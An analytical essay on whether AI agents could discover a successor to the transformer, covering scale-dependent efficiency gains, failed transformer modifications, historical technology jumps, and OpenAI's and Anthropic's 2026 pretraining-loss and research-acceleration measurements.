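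In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. It also cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Digital Today reports that by May 2026 it had reduced errors in detecting DNA variants by 30%, and that the payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of large transformer models.

Doubling the training speed is a large gain, but the models were still transformers. Beyer (2026), who announced the system's general release to Google Cloud customers in July, says it improves a baseline algorithm "rather than rewriting code from scratch". Most of its record is therefore evidence that it refines existing algorithms well. That may be due as much to what customers ask for as to what the method can do.

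### How much carries over to neural architectures

Mathematicians judge a proof only when it is complete, so a model can work on one for millions of tokens without the unfinished version being rejected as worse than an earlier one. But a half-finished architecture usually gets a score, and a loop that keeps only improvements will discard it for scoring below the current design.

A mathematical agent can also check many parts of a proof separately. In the earlier example, an agent that gets each of six parts right half the time needs 64 attempts on average to get them all right at once. If it can check each part before going on, it needs an average of 12 attempts at single parts. With a one-in-ten chance per part, checking cuts the number from a million to 60. Real proofs are harder than this because a correct step may not help prove the theorem. An agent designing an architecture can check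 separately that each piece of code runs, as Genesys did, but it often can't tell whether a piece helps until it has trained the whole network.

Checking a proof takes little computing and gives a definite answer. Maier describes a blogger who rebuilt and rechecked the formal proof of the Fourier result on a desktop Mac in about four hours. According to Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI says it spent less than $2,000 on each of ten earlier mathematical results. ASI-ARCH's experiments on tiny networks averaged about 11 GPU-hours each, and the advantages seen in these networks shrank in larger ones.

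A proof also covers every problem size, although the gain may appear only at sizes nobody will ever use, as with 3SUM. Architecture experiments, by contrast, show only what happens at the size tested, so researchers have to guess whether the advantage will last at a larger one.

Chip design lies in between. *What the Architect Owns* describes how designers move from quick, imprecise models to slow, accurate simulations as a design gets closer to manufacture. Frostbite's agents could run many programs on a software model without training anything. The first version's numbers were wrong, but the team kept developing the concept. Researchers would need the same patience with a new neural architecture, and each test would take more resources and give a noisier result.

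The results also have a selection problem. Willison points out that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. If it tried 20 problems, the success rate would be a remarkable one in two, but if it tried 10,000, the rate would be only one in a thousand. Even the lower rate is useful in mathematics because solutions are easy to check, but it would be far less useful for architectures if each failure meant a large training run.

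The ability to find a neglected idea and combine it with others seems most likely to carry over. Claude did this with Schönhage's identity, and Frostbite's agents did it with interaction nets. Neural network researchers have also dropped many designs after poor early results, sometimes on much weaker hardware. Agents have the best chance of reviving one if its advantage shows up in small experiments. If the advantage appears only in large models, agents will still need to train those models, even if they are good at proofs.

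## How uneven past progress in AI methods has been

Much of the improvement in AI training efficiency may have come from a single large design change, the transformer, whose advantage grew as people trained bigger models. Efficiency has risen nearly every year, which suggests a steady stream of small inventions, but the transformer's growing advantage could also produce that pattern.

### Compute-equivalent gain

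Researchers often measure a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much computation the old method would need to match the new one. If the old method takes 3,000 hours on a graphics processor to reach a certain score and the new one takes 1,000, the gain is 3.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of about tenfold per year for the efficiency gain from better software, with a plausible range of twofold to 50-fold. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at the tenfold rate DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Yet both are transformers, and the differences between them seem too small to explain a gain that large.

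One possible explanation is that the gain from a method can change with the amount of computation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write the gain as a function *f(C)*, where the new method does as well with *C/f(C)* operations as the old one does with *C*. One small experiment is enough to measure *f* if it is the same at every *C*. If *f* changes with *C*, the method is a scale-dependent improvement, and a small experiment can be very misleading.

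### Many small gains and one large one

Gundlach and colleagues first tested past refinements to the transformer and its training. They took a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative (an ablation), and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text.

| Refinement | Compute-equivalent gain |
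|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a newer optimizer, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05 |

They then trained three kinds of network at a range of sizes: an LSTM, a modern transformer, and a "retro" transformer with four parts changed back to roughly their 2017 versions. As computation grew, the two transformers improved at nearly the same rate, so the refinements were worth about as much in the larger networks as in the smaller ones. The LSTM improved more slowly, so it fell further behind.

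In the paper's first version, the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM was a factor of about 6 at 10¹⁵ operations. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a factor of 28 at 10¹⁷ operations, and the paper extrapolated to 91 at the scale used in 2017. The paper's revised version gives 7.9 and 29 for the two measured gains and 77 for 2017.

A power law explains this pattern. Suppose that the loss, minus the part no model can remove, falls with computation *C* in proportion to *C*^(−α) for the LSTM and *C*^(−β) for the transformer. Setting the two losses equal gives a gain proportional to *C*^(1 − α/β), which is constant if the exponents are the same. The rise from 6 to 28 over a hundredfold increase in computation implies that 1 − α/β is about one third, so the gain slightly more than doubles each time computation grows tenfold.

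The paper identifies one other scale-dependent change, which concerns the use of computing power rather than the architecture. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule, named after Jared Kaplan, for dividing a computing budget between a bigger network and more training text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla project showed that the rule put too much of the budget into network size. By 2023 the correction gave a gain of about 3.7-fold.

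The revised paper puts the total gain over the LSTM at a factor of 3,360 for the amount of computation used in 2023. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else in the analysis about 2.6. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the two scale-dependent changes, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

### How one change can look like steady progress

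The computation used for notable AI models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows with the cube root of computation, it grows by a factor of 4.1^(1/3), or about 1.6, each year. This would amount to about 60% annual progress even if no one invented a new method. The paper's figure is 63%.

The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only a few parts of the network run for each word. Measured against an LSTM, the models' efficiency grows by 63% a year, but measured against an ordinary transformer, every model has the same twofold gain, so there is no progress over the series.

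The paper's first version extended the estimate to 2025 and found a total gain of about 21,400-fold. Forethought, a research organisation, compares this with a scenario in which training runs stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. The gain would then have been only 155-fold, nearly all of it from replacing the LSTM. Averaged over the eight years from 2017, efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second.

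*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier study of published results from hundreds of models, found no clear slowdown in progress after the transformer's release. That is what you would expect if the transformer's advantage kept growing. The study estimated the transformer's gain at 7.2-fold (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of progress at the average rate of about threefold a year. At that rate, the 77-fold gain in the revised *Origin* paper is equivalent to about four years.

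So it is unclear whether the transformer was worth enough years of progress to count as a jump. It would count under the larger estimate but fall just short under the smaller one. The average rate also includes growth from the transformer itself. If progress before 2017 was slower than that average, the transformer was worth more years than either estimate.

### How far to trust the estimate

The biggest weakness of the *Origin* paper is its extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments in the first version used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, while some conclusions concern models trained with 10²³. A small error in the slope becomes a large error over that range, and the slope might also change.

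The LSTM may also have had worse settings than the transformer. People spent years learning how to scale up transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling up LSTMs. In one test they turned off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, and the LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. Other untried settings could narrow the gap further.

Better training data are another explanation for the gains since 2019. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, paired public model recipes with public text collections from different years. At 10¹⁹ operations, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave a gain of 12.0, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one gave 3.7. All the recipes were for transformers, so the smaller figure is another sign that refining the transformer has brought modest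 gains, at least before the faster fall in loss covered in the next section.

The experiment scored models on mostly multiple-choice questions, and it was probably too small to show some scale-dependent gains. Its write-up also argues that work on model design helped mainly by letting people use more computation at all, because large networks often become unstable during training. A compute-equivalent gain measured in small models doesn't capture this benefit.

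Mixture-of-experts may be an exception to the rule that refinements bring small, constant gains. Gundlach and colleagues assume it brings a constant twofold gain, based on earlier work. Forethought cites two other studies, one that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and one that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, with the gain growing with scale in both. The estimates differ widely, but if the gain does grow with scale, at least one change within the transformer family was also scale-dependent.

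### Valleys that close as computation grows

If a method's gain can grow with scale, a new design can also be worse than the old one in small experiments but better in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility but don't give a confirmed example.

Suppose a new architecture performs as well as the transformer at 10²² operations, and its gain over the transformer grows with the cube root of computation, as the transformer's gain over the LSTM did.

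| Operations | Gain of the new design | What an experiment would show |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.01 | It needs 100 times as much computation |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.1 | It needs 10 times as much |
| 10²² | 1 | The designs are equal |
| 10²⁵ | 10 | The transformer needs 10 times as much |

This design performs very poorly at the scale of most automated architecture searches, so a search that keeps only improvements would discard it. But researchers can reach it without crossing a fitness valley, because each row of the table has its own fitness landscape, and the valley gets shallower from one row to the next until it disappears. With computation growing 4.1-fold a year, moving down one row takes about five years.

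An agent could look for designs like this by testing each one at several small sizes and comparing the trends. Here the deficit shrinks from 100-fold at 10¹⁶ operations to about 46-fold at 10¹⁷, which might be enough to notice. But most bad designs also have large deficits, and noise will make some of those deficits appear to shrink.

Some training methods may have become useful only once models were large enough. Epoch AI suggests that training on human feedback and training models to reason would have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, although both became very important for larger ones. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good at small scale but not at large scale. ASI-ARCH's designs may be examples, since their lead over Gated DeltaNet shrank as the models grew.

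The transformer was probably never hidden in this way. ASI-ARCH's small experiments each took about 10¹⁷ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. At that scale, the modern transformer already has about a 28-fold gain over the LSTM. A search of that size that started from LSTMs could therefore have easily detected the advantage of a well-built transformer, if it had generated one.

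If we extrapolate the power law backwards, the two would be equal at a few trillion operations, which a graphics processor from 2012 could do in seconds. The power law may well fail for such tiny networks, and the modern transformer includes refinements that nobody had in 2012. Still, the estimate suggests that researchers had enough computation to see the transformer's advantage years before they had the idea.

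### Parts that suit each other

Multiplying the separate gains of the four parts that differ between the modern and retro transformers gives 3.55, but when Gundlach and colleagues compared the two designs directly, the gain was only 1.33. They liken this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform much worse than it did in a Model T. Replacing one part of a well-matched design lowers performance by more than that part contributes on its own, because the other parts don't suit the replacement.

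This is a form of epistasis, and the numbers imply a fitness valley. Reverting only the position of the normalization in the modern transformer raises the computation it needs by a factor of 1.87, while the full retro design needs only 1.33 times as much as the modern one. So a researcher who started with the retro design and moved the normalization last would pass through a design worse than the one they started with.

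But the evidence for this valley is weak. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted across many sizes, while the gains for single parts come from individual training runs at one size. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual runs for the combined comparison too, the gain was 2.7. That is above 1.87, so the valley disappears, though the parts still seem to interact because the gain is below 3.55.

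A part can also suit one architecture and not another. The optimizer Adam helps transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

### Why new designs start behind

Any rival to the transformer has to compete with a design that has had nine years of such adjustments. Even proposals that keep most of the transformer usually fail to improve it. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 published modifications in one codebase, compared them with a 223-million-parameter transformer, and found that most gave no meaningful improvement.

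Most of the successful modifications were small, made the model bigger or slower, or were invented in the same codebase that the researchers used. The Evolved Transformer, which Google's evolutionary search had found, belonged to a group of architectures that generally did badly. Mistakes in rebuilding the methods could have caused some of the failures, so the researchers asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the code. Six replied, and all said it was correct.

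In Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, a team at Tencent repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications and a model of 1.2 billion parameters. The unmodified transformer averaged 48.3% on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Six modifications seemed to help, but after a correction for having tested so many, only two still counted as improvements:

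- Softpick, a form of attention that completely ignores words with low relevance, added 0.9 percentage points.
- HybridNorm, which normalizes signals at different points in different parts of the network, added 0.7 points. At 3 billion parameters it failed to train in all three attempts.

Even Softpick's success is uncertain. The correction relies on an estimate of random variation from only three runs of the unmodified transformer. A direct comparison of three runs of each design gives a p-value of 0.0053, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.0026.

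Like the architecture benchmarks, both studies gave nearly every design the same training settings, so they mainly test whether a modification works as a drop-in replacement. AttnRes, which the Kimi team proposed in 2026, scored 6.1 points below the unmodified transformer. It may be a bad idea, or it may need different settings or a larger model, and we can't tell which from this test.

Zhao and colleagues also found that loss can be a poor guide to test performance. Replacing the usual way of weighting words in attention with a sigmoid function raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 points. An automated loop that selects changes only by loss, as Karpathy's does, could keep a change that slightly lowers the loss but damages other abilities.

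Computer chips and software give the transformer another advantage. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. The transformer's parallel design already suited graphics processors in 2017. Chip designers have since built hardware with transformers in mind, which makes it more expensive to try something else. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could lead the field to neglect text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it one token at a time.

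Compute-equivalent gain leaves this advantage out because it counts operations, not time. If a new architecture needs half as many operations as a transformer but existing chips run them at a third of the speed, training takes 50% longer. The design has a gain of 2, but a company would probably stay with the transformer until someone wrote better software or built a suitable chip.

A scale-dependent design can eventually overcome such handicaps. Poor tuning and unsuitable chips might cut its efficiency by a factor of 10. If that factor stays roughly constant while the design's own efficiency gain grows with the cube root of computation, a thousandfold increase in computation makes up for the loss. Forethought similarly argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026, even an awful implementation would then obviously beat an LSTM, because it might still be 100 times as efficient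 instead of 1,000 times.

### Hybrids

Companies have begun to make larger changes to the transformer but have mostly kept attention. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) cites Google's Gemma 3n and DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which compresses the information the model stores about earlier text.

Others have replaced only some of the attention layers. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in 2025, three out of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet and the fourth uses ordinary attention. IBM's Granite 4.0 models, from the same year, have many more Mamba2 layers than attention layers.

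Hybrid models get around some of the incumbent's advantages. Their designers keep most of the tuned parts, training methods and software, and the remaining attention layers make up for what the new layers do badly. If the model never gets worse as designers replace more attention layers until none are left, there is no fitness valley on the way to a model without attention.

So far the last steps seem to be the harder ones. The Chinese company MiniMax used mostly linear attention in its M1 model, then went back to ordinary attention throughout in M2. It reported that hybrids of the two had looked as good as ordinary attention on standard tests but were worse at complex reasoning in larger models. Hybrids could therefore be a stage on the way to a replacement for ordinary attention, or a local optimum.

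### Jumps in other technologies

The history of AI is short and contains at most a few changes as large as the transformer. To get a larger sample, AI Impacts applied its years-of-progress measure to 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers counted jumps of more than ten years as substantial and jumps of more than a hundred as large. They judged separately whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the result to be convincing.

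The researchers found 63 events that caused substantial discontinuities. Ten of these caused large discontinuities that clearly broke with the earlier trend, and such breaks accounted for 14% of all progress in an average trend. The researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so the share for technology in general is probably lower.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events, which had several different causes. The jump made by the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, depended on a threshold in range. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft already flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly as fast as the record ocean liner of 1909, but planes couldn't compete with ships until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then, planes had become so much faster that the first flight raised the speed record about fourfold.

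Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons used a new physical process and were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Other jumps happened mainly because somebody wanted a record-sized object. For example, the German army's Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles into the air, but it was inaccurate and the shells were small.

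The temperature record for superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, is perhaps the closest match to a new architecture. Most physicists thought theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found that an unexpected kind of ceramic superconducted at around that temperature. This was only modestly ahead of the trend, but a year later a related material worked at over 90 kelvin. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. In 14 of the 15 trends where the rate of progress changed sharply, at least one of those changes coincided with a discontinuity.

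Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had a discontinuity of ten years or more. The image-recognition trend included AlexNet, the 2012 network that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the earlier results, though those results covered just two years. Ten years is also a high threshold in a field that moves this fast, and the transformer would fall short of it on either of the estimates above.

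The flight across the Atlantic also suggests that a scale-dependent architecture would cause a jump only if its adoption were delayed. When it overtakes the transformer, its gain is exactly 1, so a company that switches right away sees faster progress from then on but no sudden improvement. Adoption might be delayed because nobody has had the idea, the software isn't ready or early tests were too small. If the gain grows with the cube root of computation, and computation keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, the gain would reach about 100 after ten years of delay.

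## Measurements from AI companies in 2026

An AI company that found a much better architecture would have good reason to keep it secret, but its models would still improve. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements that AI companies rarely share. Several show faster progress in 2026. It is harder to tell whether any of that progress came in jumps, and harder still to tell how much of it is due to AI.

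### OpenAI's loss record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist released the pretraining losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt loss as a common measure for safety standards.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to compute the loss. For each token in the sample, you look up the probability that the model gave to the correct token, take the negative natural logarithm, and then average the results. Reversing the logarithm turns a loss back into a typical probability. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values from Pachocki's post, which work out as follows:

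| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Where OpenAI places it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities |

The decline in loss was very uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. The main exception in between was GPT-4.5, a larger model that did about as well as the later GPT-5.5. Losses began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was large. An unreleased OpenAI model has an even lower loss.

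METR, which independently evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to these losses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The exact ratio depends on the method, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

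Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown. If computation grows by the same factor every year, the remaining avoidable loss falls by the same fraction each year, so the absolute yearly fall shrinks. A sevenfold increase needs another explanation, such as better methods, better data or an unusually large increase in computation.

### A break in slope or a step

METR's fit has a break in slope, which means the loss starts to fall faster but doesn't drop suddenly. If one new design had caused a large jump in model performance, the loss would have dropped at once and then gone back to falling at the old rate.

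With so few models, it can be hard to tell, for example, whether the loss followed METR's steeper line from February 2026 or dropped by 0.1 within the first month and otherwise kept falling at the old rate.

| Months after the break | Total fall with a steeper slope | Total fall with one sudden drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.102 |
| 5 | 0.065 | 0.109 |
| 9 | 0.117 | 0.117 |

The two descriptions give the same total after nine months, so only models from the first few months could show which is right, and a model's loss also depends on its size. METR's fit excludes the unreleased model, which leaves about a dozen points for estimating four parameters: the starting level, the two slopes and the date of the break. A curve with one sudden drop also has four parameters.

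The actual losses fell in several stages, from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2 and then to the unreleased model, which is evidence against one sudden drop. But the record doesn't rule out several smaller drops in quick succession, which would look much like a steeper slope.

The loss didn't fall very steadily before 2026 either. GPT-4's loss was about 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, which is more than three years of progress at 0.022 a year, and OpenAI used far more computation for GPT-4. The loss then hardly changed for almost three years, apart from GPT-4.5. The rate of 0.022 a year therefore averages one big drop and a long flat stretch, which makes it a poor baseline for deciding whether a change counts as a jump.

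By that baseline, a fall of 0.117 would equal more than five years of progress. It would count as a jump if a single design change had caused it. But a new model usually combines changes to its architecture, data, training method and size, so even a clear drop between two models would not show that any one of those changes had a large effect.

Some of the pattern could also come from the way OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change, introduced with GPT-4o in 2024, in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. If the new tokens contain more text on average, each one is harder to predict. With 5% more text per token, for example, an equally good model would have a loss of about 0.955 instead of 0.91. That would hide about two years of progress at the old rate and make the loss from 2023 to 2025 look flatter than it was. Measuring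 bits per byte, as Karpathy's loop does, avoids the problem. However, a change made in 2024 can't explain the fall in 2026.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. The sample also consists entirely of code, so a company could lower this loss by training on more or better code, without improving its model's predictions of other text as much.

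### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

AI help with research is one possible cause. Interviews in a report that OpenAI published four days before its loss record give some support to this explanation. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. But when asked about certain ideas behind the earlier GPT-6 Astra, they credited those to humans.

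Given the timing, AI help is a more plausible explanation for the later models than for the start of the decline. OpenAI must have done much of the research behind the first improved models before they came out in early 2026. In March 2026, its agents could complete only 23% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that researchers gave them. They could still have saved researchers a lot of time on tasks they didn't finish alone, but agents that weak are unlikely to have caused most of a sevenfold change.

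gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a page of comments on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that doesn't require much AI help. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit. By gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used computing power it had already built up for a few larger training runs. Outside estimates put the length of the biggest runs at three to four months, and gw infers a gap of five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, so there was enough time for this.

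gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out. It does fit the flat years before 2026 well. If the loss had fallen steadily from GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 in autumn 2026, the rate would have been about 0.04 a year. That is roughly twice METR's earlier rate and about a quarter of its later one. On this view, much of the apparent acceleration is progress that arrived late.

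gw's explanation combines larger models with two years of saved-up research, but larger models alone could have lowered the loss. GPT-4.5 shows that a larger model could reach a much lower loss well before the break. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training computation, which the company didn't publish. Without those figures, outsiders can't work out the compute-equivalent gain, because they can't tell how much of the fall came from more computation. Bigger training runs also make scale-dependent improvements more valuable, so the effects of scale and research may be hard to separate even with the figures.

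Better training data could also have contributed. In the small-scale experiment described in the previous section, Patel and Han found a much larger gain from newer text than from newer model recipes. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the same was true of its models in 2026.

The next few models should help test gw's explanation. A decline from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of OpenAI's next range, would take between five and six months at 0.156 a year, but almost two years at 0.04 a year. If the decline soon slows to roughly the lower rate, 2026 was probably a year of catching up. A continued fast decline would be harder to interpret, since either AI help or further increases in computation could cause it.

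### Anthropic's loss curve

On December 4, Anthropic published its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 scaling rule appears in the previous section, is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so the levels of their losses aren't comparable.

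This gives gw's explanation some support. A company that had kept improving its pretraining had less progress to catch up on and showed a less obvious break. But if Anthropic's loss really did start falling faster, OpenAI's delays can't explain that. Both companies used more AI help in 2026 and may also have increased the size of their training runs.

### Why capability scores tell a different story

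After pretraining, a model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI's first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, came from heavier use of this method in 2024. The loss is measured before this stage, so it doesn't reflect these improvements. According to Techkoll, Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability but almost no change in loss.

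*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, a reasoning model, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning.

Capability scores like these combine results from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI reports that the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for non-reasoning models. The 22-point rise from GPT-4o to o3 took less than a year, but would have taken almost four years at the slower rate.

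This comes closer to a jump than anything in the loss record. It doesn't quite fit the definition, because the gain was spread across several models, and Epoch AI notes that companies also began using more computation to run their models around the same time. The gain also came mainly from a change in training, and the basic architecture stayed the same. So a company can make several years of progress in one year without finding anything like a replacement for the transformer.

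The capability scores also don't match the losses for 2026. Neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows a break when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced METR's latest capability results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Two weeks later, in a note of December 5, three of them suggested an explanation for the mismatch.

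According to Techkoll's account of the note, a model's results depend both on how well it predicts text and on how well it uses extra output tokens, for example to reason for longer. The balance between these abilities has varied among OpenAI's models. Both indices let models write a lot before they answer, so gains from longer reasoning could have kept the capability scores rising while the loss was flat. If those gains then slowed as pretraining improved, the scores could have kept rising at a steady rate.

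METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note it reviews less thoroughly than its full reports. The hypothesis fits an older result from Epoch AI, which looked for an earlier acceleration in four capability measures and found it in all but WeirdML V2. That test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so a model has fewer chances to benefit from trial and error. Epoch AI's related explanation is that companies hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions.

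### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast on clearly defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks AI help probably explains most of the speedup.

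Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are very uncertain about how to combine it.

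METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from a faster increase in training computation. It could still have come from a change in how Anthropic uses its computation, more staff or a better idea from humans. dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring as a major factor. Another favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, except to say that it didn't involve AI.

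dprkay also redrew METR's graph of capability scores to see whether a sudden rise would fit. During 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its previous largest, Opus. METR's analysis counts against a sudden rise with no later change in slope. But dprkay found that a sudden rise with Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, matches the data quite well. The scores have large error bars, and some of the models are probably early and later versions from the same pretraining run, so they provide less independent evidence than the number of points suggests.

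According to dprkay, Anthropic's data show both a step in performance and a faster trend. The step would still not be evidence of a new architecture. Companies don't use the same amount of computation for every model, so a larger family can stand out even when total computation grows smoothly. dprkay suggests that the Opus models released around the same time may have used less computation than expected from the trend, which would make Mythos look like a bigger advance.

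*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that the writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, challenges METR's explanation more directly. In a comment on the assessment, nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each had one speed-up of roughly twofold, OpenAI in mid-to-late 2024 with its first reasoning models and Anthropic in late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents, because agents weren't good enough at the time. Anthropic's may therefore be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year later.

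The argument also explains why the industry as a whole hasn't sped up twice. OpenAI led after its own speed-up, and Anthropic caught up after the next one. If each speed-up had doubled the rate for everyone, the best models would now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Nostalgebraist sees no sign of that.

But reinforcement learning has almost no effect on pretraining loss, so it can't easily explain a faster fall in Anthropic's. If that fall is real, something in pretraining improved too. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker than for OpenAI, so it doesn't settle the disagreement. METR may also have seen internal data that rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, but readers of the redacted report can't tell.

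One doubling is compatible with both explanations, but they differ on what should happen next. Adopting reinforcement learning at scale should raise the rate of progress once, whereas if AI help is the main cause, better models should keep speeding up research. The next section covers this feedback loop.

### Which research tasks agents can do

OpenAI's own data give a more detailed picture of how much research its agents can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the agents complete tasks that researchers hand to them, without further help. The success rates rose quickly between March and October:

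| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The Rundown AI cautions that the mix of tasks changed over this period. Researchers may have learned which tasks to give the agents, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. That would make the agents more useful, but the table doesn't measure their ability alone.

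Success also varied a lot with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for users).

Companies have tuned their inference code for transformers and close relatives, but a very different network would need new code. Given their low success rate on inference code, unaided agents would find it easier to improve an architecture that already has good software.

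OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite these failures. In October, the agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as before. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. Running time and opinions don't measure research results, though, and interviewees still complained about the agents' research judgement.

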